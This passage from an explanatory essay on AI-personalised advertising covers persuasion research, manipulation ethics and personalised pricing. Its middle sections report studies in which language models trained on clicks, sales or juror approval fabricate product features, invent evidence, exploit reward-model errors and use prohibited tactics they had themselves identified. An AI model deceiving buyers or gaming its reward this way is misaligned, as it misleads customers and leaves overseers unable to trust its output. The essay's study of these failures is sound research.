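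Two other studies found similar reactions. The McCombs School of Business' *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers* reports that personalised advertisements nearly doubled people's feeling of being watched. Each additional point of resentment towards the advertisement went with a drop of about half a point in willingness to buy, on a seven-point scale. The Advertising Research Foundation describes a study in which AI-generated faces made advertisements more effective when they moderately resembled the viewer, but could backfire when the resemblance was too close.

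The upside-down U may not apply everywhere. *Effects of AI-generated personalized financial recommendations on engagement, intrusiveness, and fatigue* reports an experiment with 222 people in which engagement rose from low to moderate personalisation and then levelled off. The most personalised recommendations seemed the least intrusive. Those participants had just answered questions about themselves and received recommendations based on their answers, so they knew where the information came from. People probably object less to tailoring when they have supplied the data for that purpose than when a company has inferred it.

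This gives advertisers a reason to hide how much they know. A company that has inferred a customer's divorce could show her holidays for one without mentioning the divorce. She might find that advertisement moderately personalised and like it, even though it uses the same data as one that mentioned the divorce would. Lower approval therefore discourages noticeable tailoring but does little to discourage the use of personal data.

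### How far the results from politics apply

The most impressive results on AI persuasion come from politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK discuss a policy in writing with an AI or a human, and measured their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The AI moved people about 14 points towards its side, compared with a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points.

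The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54, and conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A ten-word headline has no room for that much information. The conversations also typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend discussing a product like detergent.

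Tailoring seems to contribute little in politics too. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages changed people's political attitudes, but that fitting them to the individual added little compared with a single general message. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on recent experiments, puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. However, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

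Opinions may also be easier to change than purchases. A survey respondent only has to move a slider, whereas a shopper has to pay, may already have a full bottle at home and can compare the product with its rivals. Many people know little about a given policy, so a few facts can change their view, but they have used detergent for years. On the other hand, political opinions are often part of a person's identity and a choice of detergent rarely is, so a small nudge might be enough to make someone switch brands.

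A donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer to a purchase because it involved real money. Participants talked with either an AI or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked with a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. Still, the money was a small bonus from the study, which is easier to give away than one's own money.

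These effects faded over time. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate. This fading matters less to a shop than to a political campaign, because an advertisement with a "Shop now" button only has to persuade the customer until they buy.

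## Does optimising for clicks and sales make advertisements less truthful?

A shopper may prefer a watch case made of "soft silicone" to one whose description doesn't mention the material. If a model invented the silicone, a simulated shopper can't discover this as a real buyer would, because it never receives the product. Training that rewards the model when shoppers choose the product it describes therefore also rewards invented details, unless its claims are checked.

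Suppose a model writes two descriptions of the case and 20 simulated shoppers choose between them. The accurate one gets nine votes and the one that mentions silicone gets 11, so the model learns to imitate the second. Even without any intention to deceive, it becomes more likely to add attractive details, some of which will be false.

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) aims to maximise the click-through rate of a new text minus that of the human-written text for the same product. The formula does not account for whether either text is true.

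### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for customers makes models less honest. They had two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, write one-paragraph sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of 1,024 electronics products. They told the models to encourage people to buy while staying true to the description.

For each product, GPT-4o mini played 20 customers, each of whom commented on two pitches and then chose one. The personas were short biographies, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways:

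- Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other. The loss, or training penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the winning text.
- Text feedback adds a second loss of the same kind for the customers' comments. The model therefore also learns to predict what each of the 20 customers will say about the pitches.

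El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 other products. To detect misrepresentation, they asked GPT-4o whether each pitch recommended or excused conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, a question based on US consumer law.

| Model and training | Choices won against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
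| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3% sales gain, along with a 5.7% rise in pitches flagged as deceptive, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise, along with a 5.9% sales gain. Every customer had to buy one of two products, so the 6.3% measures how far the trained model's share of choices exceeded one half, not growth in total sales.

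The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024, and it comes entirely from one of El and Zou's three runs of the test. In that run, GPT-4o flagged 1.76% of Llama's pitches before training with text feedback and 2.73% after. In the other two runs, it flagged 2.54% both before and after.

Rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misrepresentation in all three runs, but its pitches hardly sold better. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by demographics such as age and income. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches flagged for misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and it increased in every run. Qwen's share stayed at about 1.2% with the same method, although its pitches won 57.8% of the choices. So training on customers' choices may well make misrepresentation more common, but these increases were small and did not closely follow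 the gains in sales.

The test may have missed some invented details because it checked for deceptive conduct in general and did not compare each claim with the description. Human annotators reviewed 20 of its results and disagreed with two, both misleading pitches that the test had not flagged. Twenty results are too few to measure errors precisely when only about 2% of pitches are flagged.

The silicone claim comes from a pitch for a Garmin watch case. Before training, the pitch did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, it mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, "soft and flexible silicone material". The case may be silicone, as many are, but its description didn't mention silicone.

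Real people also preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed participants 49 pairs of pitches, each with one from the original Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. Only 38 people made these choices, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices. False claims probably don't explain much of the preference, because at a rate of 2.6%, the test would flag only one or two of the 49 trained pitches.

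### Stronger training, more fabrication

Later work found much larger effects. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any factual claim the list didn't support as a fabrication. Another model played a juror and output the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was mainly the increase in that probability over three rounds of argument.

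The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, training increased the smaller model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points and its fabrications from about one per case to more than six. After training, nearly all cases with the sceptical juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% when the juror started undecided.

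The trained models also fabricated more in other tasks, such as playing a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. But honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's opinion. The reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion, so training could reinforce whichever was easier to find.

Wei and colleagues' results may differ from El and Zou's partly because Wei and colleagues counted each unsupported claim. They also used more intensive training, which rewarded the size of each change in opinion. An advertisement has less room for invented claims than three rounds of courtroom argument, so these numbers don't apply to headlines.

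In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama model as a shopping assistant, a role closer to advertising, before and after training it on immediate user satisfaction. The model had a table of product features that the shopper couldn't see. When the table showed that a product lacked a feature the shopper wanted, the model claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't include that information, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

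A separate measure of what the model treated as true suggested that it still knew the facts, but its claims no longer depended on them. In the courtroom experiment, training also made the models worse at recognising fabrications when asked. An advertiser therefore shouldn't rely on the model that wrote the copy to identify fabrications in it.

### Training on real clicks

Advertisers were optimising copy for clicks before today's large models existed. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, a 2023 survey, describes reinforcement learning as a widely used way to do this.

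Meta's AdLlama, which raised click-through rates by 6.7%, learned from about seven million pairs of past advertisements. Jiang and colleagues first trained a reward model, a separate model that scores texts. It estimates the probability that the first of two texts will get the higher click-through rate from their scores, r₁ and r₂:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the first text scores 1.2 and the second 0.7, the probability that the first is better is about 62%. On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time. AdLlama then learned to write high-scoring texts, with penalties for excessive length and for departing too far from its original behaviour.

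None of these terms measures truth, and Jiang and colleagues do not report testing whether the advertisements became less accurate. They did find that with too much training, the model began to exploit errors in the reward model and produced irrelevant or repetitive text. They therefore used a second reward model and a small human evaluation to decide when to stop training. Neither would necessarily catch an appealing false claim. The advertiser had to approve each text, which may have removed some errors, but nobody has reported how many.

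Baidu, the Chinese search company, has published a more useful comparison. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write search advertisements, adding one kind of reward at a time. In the table, "conversions" is the predicted share of an advertisement's appearances that lead to a click and then a purchase or other desired action. "Content quality" combines factual correctness, relevance and the avoidance of risky claims.

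| Rewards used in training | Conversions | Content quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Adding predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Adding variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Adding content quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties tied to specific words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions lowered content quality by about a quarter. Adding a reward for quality raised it above its original level, but the final system had less than half the predicted conversions of the version trained without variety or quality rewards. The true difference may be smaller, because that version may have learned to exploit errors in the prediction. Wang and colleagues also don't report correctness separately, so some of the decline in quality could be a loss of relevance rather than correctness.

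In a live test, the final system raised conversions by 9.19% over Baidu's older model, even with the added quality rewards. Its texts passed the company's compliance screening 94% of the time, up from 73%. But the screening checks for breaches of advertising rules, and a text could pass it while getting a product's ingredients wrong.

### Supplying facts and checking copy

The simplest remedy is to give the model a list of facts and tell it to use nothing else. The property-writing system in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) receives details such as price and number of bedrooms directly. Predictions about what will appeal affect only which features it emphasises. Its descriptions were mostly faithful to the listings, and more faithful on these hard facts than human estate agents' descriptions. But an agent who has visited a house may know things that the listing leaves out, so a statement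 the listing doesn't support isn't always false.

Instructions alone are a weaker safeguard against false claims. El and Zou's models were told to stay true to the product description but didn't always do so, and some of the sales agents in *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) offered discounts that weren't in their product scripts, despite explicit instructions.

A separate checker can compare the copy with the facts and remove claims they don't support, as the filter for Douyin titles does. Its usefulness depends on how often it flags accurate copy. Suppose 260 of 10,000 advertisements contain a false claim, and a checker catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the accurate ones. It would flag 208 false advertisements and 487 accurate ones, and miss 52 false ones. Deleting all 695 flagged advertisements would waste a lot of good copy, but having a person review them would take much less work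 than reading all 10,000.

A checker is also only as good as its facts, so it can't confirm the testimonials in Alice's advertisement unless the seller supplies them.

Human reviewers can ask for that evidence, but they can't read everything. The online retailer that used nearly 2.7 million AI-written messages would have needed 7,500 hours to read them at ten seconds each. A practical compromise might be to have a person approve a list of claims once, such as "removes grass stains at 30°C", and let the model vary only the wording around them. The reviewer also needs a reason to be strict, because an advertiser who gets more clicks by describing the case as "silicone" might not try very hard to check what it is made of.

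Companies that provide models could impose limits too. OpenAI's training service refused El and Zou's election task as unsafe but accepted their sales task.

### Changing the reward

Wei and colleagues compared several ways to prevent misconduct by their prosecutor models. Explaining which tactics were acceptable, or first training the models on clean examples, initially reduced misconduct, but most of the benefit faded once the models were trained for persuasion again. Some models correctly identified the prohibited tactics in their written reasoning and then used them anyway.

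A penalty during training worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic that a judging model found. Suppose one argument raises the probability of conviction by 0.7 but uses two such tactics, while an honest argument raises it by 0.4. The penalty reduces the first argument's reward from 0.7 to 0.1, so the honest argument earns the higher reward.

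The penalty reduced the average number of these tactics by 55% to 57%, or by 61% to 72% when the models were first trained on clean examples from a stronger model. The prosecutors still became more persuasive, but by much less than without a penalty. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change its mind. Fabrication and other distortions, which matter more in an advertisement, were harder to remove. The same judging model supplied the penalties and measured the results, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to avoid the tactics it detects.

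Models taught to recognise fabrications became almost perfect at it, but used about as many prohibited tactics as before. A separate checker might still help, because a filter can block a false claim whether or not the writing model recognises it as false.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tests another method, steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. With steering, a simulated salesperson became more honest and sold less, but the trade-off between honesty and sales was better than with instructions alone.

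Another option is to delay the reward until the consequences are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. In one version, customers gave ratings straight after the conversation. Their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their choices fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In the other version, customers first learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Satisfaction and real value then both rose.

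An advertiser could approximate this by rewarding purchases that customers don't return, rather than clicks. This would discourage falsely describing a case as silicone, since the buyer can feel the material. It would do little to discourage falsely labelling a detergent "eco-friendly", because buyers can't tell from washing clothes how it affects rivers.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes reputation penalties for dishonest selling agents. A marketplace could impose these penalties to change the agents' incentives without altering their models.

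### What a fact check misses

A model under pressure to sell can mislead buyers without lying outright. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models bargained while one side knew more than the other. Another model rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0 for an outright lie to 4, with 2 as neutral. All five models scored well below 2. They seldom lied outright, but they often made misleading claims or withheld facts that would have helped the other side. Similarly, chatbots promoting sponsored books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) often embellished but rarely invented facts.

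Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* gives the example of an investment fund advertised for its strong past returns, with no mention of its high risks. A checker that compares the claim about returns with the fund's records will find it correct. To catch the problem, it would also have to identify which omitted facts matter to a buyer.

People often disagree about whether a statement is misleading. When Liang and colleagues had human judges look for paltering (using true statements to mislead), vague qualifiers and similar faults, the judges' agreement was only slightly better than chance. A company can measure how often its copy gets a price wrong, but a score for "misleading" copy will depend heavily on who judges it.

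Tailoring also makes advertisements harder to check, because a checker normally sees one at a time. The "affordable" and "luxury" versions of the EcoClean advertisement can each pass, although the price is the same. Someone would have to compare the versions written for different people to notice the mismatch.

A fact check also doesn't show why a true statement works on a particular reader. An alarm company might tell a widow who has just started living alone that burglaries in her area rose last year. The claim could be accurate and the alarm worth buying, but the message would pass the check whether the system chose it because she is frightened or because her locks are old.

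## When is a tailored advertisement manipulative?

The alarm company's advertisement to the widow contains only true statements, and she may well need an alarm. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation depends on how the advertisement works on her, what the company was trying to do, or both. Most place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people good reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative.

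### Does the influence have to be hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by thinking about what was affecting the decision. Deception is one kind of manipulation on this view, because planting a false belief is a way to influence someone covertly.

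The definition works well for advertisements whose timing matters. Susser and colleagues see little risk in a banner that gives a doctor's contact details to visitors of a health website. But suppose the doctor is a psychiatrist who advertises to people suspected of having depression, and only at the hours when they seem to feel worst. The banner could have the same wording, but it now exploits a weakness in a way the patient can't see.

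Defining manipulation as hidden influence works less well when people see through the influence and it affects them anyway. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who is about to turn 30 and sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk considers this manipulation in plain sight. He also objects that, under this definition, influence stops being manipulation once the target notices it, so governments might try to educate the public when they should be restraining advertisers.

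Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt others are usually trying and failing to hide what they are doing, so these are failed attempts at manipulation. That may be true of a clumsy salesman, but the baby advertisements succeed.

In 2014, the legal scholar Ryan Calo explained how personal data can add to manipulation, a problem he called digital market manipulation. In a passage that Susser and colleagues quote, he predicted that companies would "discover and exploit the limits of each individual consumer's ability" to pursue their own interests. Shops have long used prices such as $9.99, which work a little on many people. Calo was concerned with a shop that learns, for example, that one customer buys on impulse after midnight and another can't resist a free gift. His concern doesn't cover a fake countdown clock shown to everyone, which requires no personal data.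 His idea is therefore more useful for explaining how tailoring could make manipulation worse than for defining it.

### Does it have to bypass reason?

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, considers influence manipulative to the degree that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to think a choice over, whether or not it is secret. One of his examples is a warning that people's risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour. If the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the warning is true, but people would probably find the actual numbers much less worrying. An alarm company could likewise tell the widow that burglaries on her street had tripled when they had risen from one to three.

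Much depends on the word "sufficiently". A car advertisement that shows an attractive couple arriving at a glamorous party gives nobody a reason to buy the car. Sunstein grants that it might count as manipulative, but regards it as acceptable by convention because everyone knows the company wants to sell cars. He thinks the objection to manipulation is stronger when manipulators act out of self-interest and when they succeed in bypassing people's deliberation.

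Barnhill (2016), in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, replies that many good choices require no deliberation. People may like a drink just because it tastes good and comes in a pretty bottle. An advertiser could still manipulate that liking with "bad inputs", such as a spurious association between the drink and happiness. The problem is then the bad input, not the drinker's failure to reflect, because nobody needs to reflect on whether they like a drink.

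An older definition covers this case better. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. According to Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells too much on something less relevant. Two extra burglaries might justify a new lock, but an advertisement that left the widow too frightened to sleep at home would be manipulative even if its figures were accurate.

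Nagging is harder to explain with Noggle's definition. If a shop sends eight reminders and the customer finally buys a lamp to make them stop, she may have no false belief or inappropriate emotion. Under Noggle's later "Mistake Account" (2025), manipulation works by inducing mistakes, which include acting against one's own better judgement. This would cover the lamp if the customer thought she shouldn't buy it. According to the encyclopedia, this extension may not convince everyone.

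Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief or emotion must actually be faulty, or whether the manipulator must think it is. A copywriter who sincerely believes in a useless skin cream would be manipulating customers only on the first view.

Klenk looks at the influencer's attitude instead. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

- They aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method.
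- They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons that exist for doing so.

He applies this to reminders from the meditation app Headspace. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them even if they showed users no reason to meditate, perhaps because reminders increase use of the app. The account also explains what is wrong in Zaire's case, provided the companies don't care whether their advertisements show her a reason to have a child.

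The drawback of this account is that it covers much ordinary selling. It implies that a grocer who puts up a truthful sign saying that strawberries are in season is acting manipulatively if they would have put up any other sign that sold as many. Klenk accepts that very many sales would count and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, but then we need another test for when to object.

### One advertisement in four versions

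Suppose a shop sells a running shoe for $90 and knows a lot about one customer. It could show her any of these lines:

1. "Available in wide fittings." This is true, and she has been searching for wide shoes.
2. "Rough week? You deserve these." Her recent activity suggests that she is sad.
3. "Sale ends tonight." The price will be the same tomorrow.
4. "New colours just in." This is also true, but she buys shoes compulsively and has tried to stop. The shop shows her the line at 1 a.m. on payday, when she usually gives in.

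The table shows whether each version is manipulative under the four definitions.

| Definition | Wide fittings | Sad mood | False deadline | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | No | Yes, unless she notices | Yes, unless she notices | Yes, unless she notices |
| Too little appeal to reflection | No | To some degree | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short | No | Only if it distorts what she feels or wants | Yes | Probably |
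| Carelessness about reasons | Depends on why the shop chose it | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The definitions come closest to agreeing on the false deadline, which is also the easiest case to check because the shop can look up its own prices.

Mentioning the wide fittings is a problem only under Klenk's definition, and only if the shop would have used any line that got more clicks. The customer would have little to complain about, since she learned something useful. But Sunstein points out that a seller can manipulate people by making a real feature seem far more important than it is. If the shop promoted the fit so heavily that she overlooked a sole that wears out in three months, even the first version could be manipulative.

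The definitions disagree most about advertisements matched to a customer's mood. The customer can't see that the shop chose the line because she seemed sad, so the influence is hidden under Susser and colleagues' definition. Noggle's definition depends on whether the advertisement leads her to make a mistake. She makes no mistake if she buys new shoes that would cheer her up for an evening, but she does if the advertisement leads her to expect that they will cure her loneliness.

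In the fourth version, the customer may fully understand why the advertisement appears at 1 a.m. and still buy the shoes. The advertisement would then no longer count as hidden influence, although her awareness hasn't helped her. Klenk discusses a similar case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague openly drinks in front of her and offers her alcohol until she relapses. Most people would probably call this manipulation even though the colleague hides nothing.

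A company can act without first choosing a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later proposal by Barnhill, who suggests identifying the specific feature that led to the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. If the complaint is about hidden influence, the company could imagine adding an honest explanation to the advertisement. "We are showing you this because you searched for wide shoes" would do the advertisement no harm, but "We are showing you this now because you usually give in after midnight" would alarm most customers.

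### What a platform knows and a buyer doesn't

These examples involve a single advertisement, but a platform can repeatedly choose what to offer the same person. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically. In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, and the user slowly learns how good they are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they have features that make them seem better than they are.

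The platform has an advantage because it can learn from other customers. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, the researchers' summary of their work, explains that data from similar users lets the platform estimate a product's quality more accurately and predict which products will seem glossy. A new user has neither kind of information. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi gave the example of impulse buying, saying that platforms can predict the forces behind it and may use them for gain.

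The same data can help a platform find a better product for a user, or a bad one whose faults she will be slow to notice. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, AI benefits users when a bad product's misleading appeal wears off quickly and harms them when it lasts.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A platform sells two monthly subscriptions. The good one is worth $2 a month more to the customer than she pays, and earns the platform $1 a month. The glossy one is worth $3 a month less to her than she pays, and earns the platform $4 a month. Once she discovers that the glossy one is a bad deal, she leaves the platform permanently.

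Over a year, the platform earns $12 from the good subscription. If the gloss lasts one month, the glossy subscription earns $4, so a platform that can tell the two subscriptions apart will offer the good one. If the gloss lasts six months, the glossy one earns $24, and the platform will offer that instead. The table shows how the customer fares with this platform and with one that has no data and picks a subscription at random.

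| How long the gloss lasts | Customer's average result without data | Customer's result with data |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $10.50 gain | $24 gain |
| Six months | $3 gain | $18 loss |

Acemoglu and colleagues find that as the number of products grows, a platform can manipulate consumers more by offering more low-quality, glossy products. Suppose each product has a 10% chance of being both low-quality and glossy. A platform with two products then has a 19% chance of having at least one of these to offer, while a platform with 20 has an 88% chance.

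The model shows that more data can harm users, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Buyers will find out at the first wash if a detergent doesn't remove stains, but a food supplement or a product labelled "eco-friendly" could seem better than it is for years.

The model is about which product a platform offers, and tailored copy could add to the problem. A platform normally has to find products that already look better than they are, whereas a language model can write a flattering description of any product for each kind of reader. Buyers might quickly stop believing the description if the product is a pair of shoes that hurt, but claims they can't check could mislead them for much longer.

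### The case for tailoring

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958, long before companies could tailor it to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites two writers who disagreed. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy, and Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence in 1997 to argue that critics vastly overestimate its power.

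Every advertisement has to put something first, so defenders of tailoring can add that it might as well be something that appeals to the reader. This is a good defence of the wide fittings, but the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify every deliberate use of it. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

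A better argument for tailored advertising is that relevance saves people effort. Mark Zuckerberg defended Facebook's data collection in 2019 by writing that people want the advertisements they see to be relevant. Gârbacea (2026) makes a broader case for personalised AI in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. She argues that it spares users from repeatedly explaining what they want, and that a system designed for the average person also steers people, but towards the majority's preferences.

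A runner with wide feet saves time if she sees an advertisement for shoes that fit. But if a company measures relevance by clicks, an advertisement for whisky may count as highly relevant to a recovering alcoholic. Gârbacea would let systems adapt style and tone freely, but would require safeguards for vulnerable people and emotionally charged situations, and the same factual accuracy for everyone. Her argument is mainly about AI that works for its user, whereas an advertising system works for the seller. Relevance therefore doesn't excuse the false deadline or the use of a compulsion.

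People are also sceptical of advertisements because they know that someone is trying to sell them something. This scepticism protects them best against familiar techniques. Viewers have seen enough car advertisements to know that buying the car won't bring them glamorous friends. They have not learned to doubt a line that software has chosen for them alone, and they may not realise that it differs from what others see. It is even harder to be sceptical of advertisements that imitate ordinary posts. But if shoppers become so sceptical that they ignore every deadline, shops with real sales will lose customers.

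The small effects researchers have measured are a serious point for the defence. If tailoring usually adds little to sales, it probably isn't overriding most people's judgement. But the average effect could be small even if the effect on a few compulsive buyers is large. And on Klenk's account, a company can act manipulatively even if nobody buys anything, just as a swindler can attempt a fraud that fools no one.

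Susser and colleagues believe that manipulation damages autonomy, the ability to decide for reasons one recognises as one's own, even when people end up better off. They would consider financial loss a secondary harm. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that online manipulation reduces autonomy needs evidence. The small effects don't settle this dispute, because sales figures don't show why people bought something.

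Accusations of manipulation can also be condescending. According to the encyclopedia, Sarah Skwire suggested that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, in their book, called certain sales practices manipulative because they considered the resulting purchases irrational. A woman who buys her fifth pair of running shoes may just like shoes. The best evidence of a compulsion would be that she has tried to stop, and other people's opinions about how many shoes she needs are weak evidence.

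### When nobody intended it

Sunstein holds that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator, and Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition, but an automated system may have no intentions. Suppose software tests 50 lines for the running shoe and finds that "New colours just in" sells best at 1 a.m. to one group of customers. Nobody at the shop decided to exploit compulsive buyers, and the software may have no concept of compulsion, having only identified people who often buy late at night.

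The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several views on whether software can manipulate people. One is that manipulation doesn't require intention, but Sunstein's comments suggest that cold weather could then count as manipulative, since it also affects people's choices without making them reflect. Another is that software doesn't manipulate anyone, which could let a company escape the charge by automating its decisions. Some philosophers prefer to say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". This describes the software reasonably well but doesn't identify who is to blame.

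A more useful response is to look for a lack of care. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator may intend only to get someone to do something, while being reckless about how. This fits a shop that wants to sell shoes and leaves the method to software. The encyclopedia also suggests that a system could be manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent it from manipulating people.

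Klenk doubted in 2021 that machines could aim to reveal reasons to people, because most AI systems couldn't understand causes. That argument is weaker now that language models can explain in detail why a runner might need wide shoes. However, a system that can give reasons won't necessarily aim to give them. A system rewarded only for clicks will keep whichever line gets the most clicks, whether or not it contains a good reason.

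Advertisers can use simulated consumers to search for weaknesses before any real person sees an advertisement. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, warn that companies and governments could use simulated people to learn how to steer real ones. A shop could tell a model to act as a compulsive buyer and test hundreds of sales lines on it. The results might not carry over to real customers, but running such a test would be strong evidence that the shop meant to exploit them.

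In less obvious cases, it makes sense to hold each party responsible for what it could have known and changed. The shop knows whether its sale ends tonight, so it is responsible for a false deadline even if a model wrote the line. The developer chose what to reward in training and could have penalised false urgency. The platform controls when the advertisement appears, and may be the only party that can see that most sales come from people who buy at 1 a.m. and try to cancel in the morning.

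The risk is that nobody checks how an advertisement affects customers. The shop may see only its total sales, the developer may never see any customers, and the platform may have no reason to examine an advertisement that is doing well. One remedy would be to make somebody responsible for checking who responds to an advertisement and whether they later regret it. If that person finds that the advertisement sells mainly to compulsive buyers and the company keeps running it, the company is knowingly exploiting those buyers, whether or not the software intended anything.

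## What happens when advertisements are fitted to spending power, mood or age?

A company that estimates how much a shopper can spend can use the estimate to change the argument, the product, the offer and the price. The table shows how this might work for EcoClean, the $20 detergent from the Tata experiments. Apart from the two slogans and the $20 price, the details are invented.

| What changes | Shopper on a budget | Wealthy shopper |
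|---|---|---|
| Argument | "Affordable EcoClean Detergent", $20 | "The Luxury Choice for the Eco-Conscious", $20 |
| Product | A $12 detergent at the top of the page | EcoClean at the top of the page |
| Offer | EcoClean for $20, with a code for $4 off | EcoClean for $20, with no code |
| Price | EcoClean for $18 | EcoClean for $22 |

Personalised persuasion changes the argument or the product to affect what people want, but everyone who buys EcoClean still pays $20. Personalised pricing changes the offer or the price, so people pay different amounts for the same bottle. A discount code is personalised pricing even though it looks like a gift, because anyone without one pays $4 more.

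Persuasion can still cost people money. FTC staff (2025) describe a hypothetical shop that identifies a customer as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers on the first page of her search results. She pays the same as anyone else for the thermometer she picks, but may never see the cheaper ones.

A shop can also use prices to persuade without changing what anybody pays. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes tests of the US grocery delivery service Instacart in which every shopper could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99. Some saw a crossed-out "original" price of $5.29 and others saw $5.59, so the same price looked like a saving of 30 or 60 cents.

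### A discount for hesitant buyers

In another of the FTC's hypothetical examples, a pharmacy sends discount codes to occasional customers who might stop shopping there, but not to regulars, because they would buy anyway.

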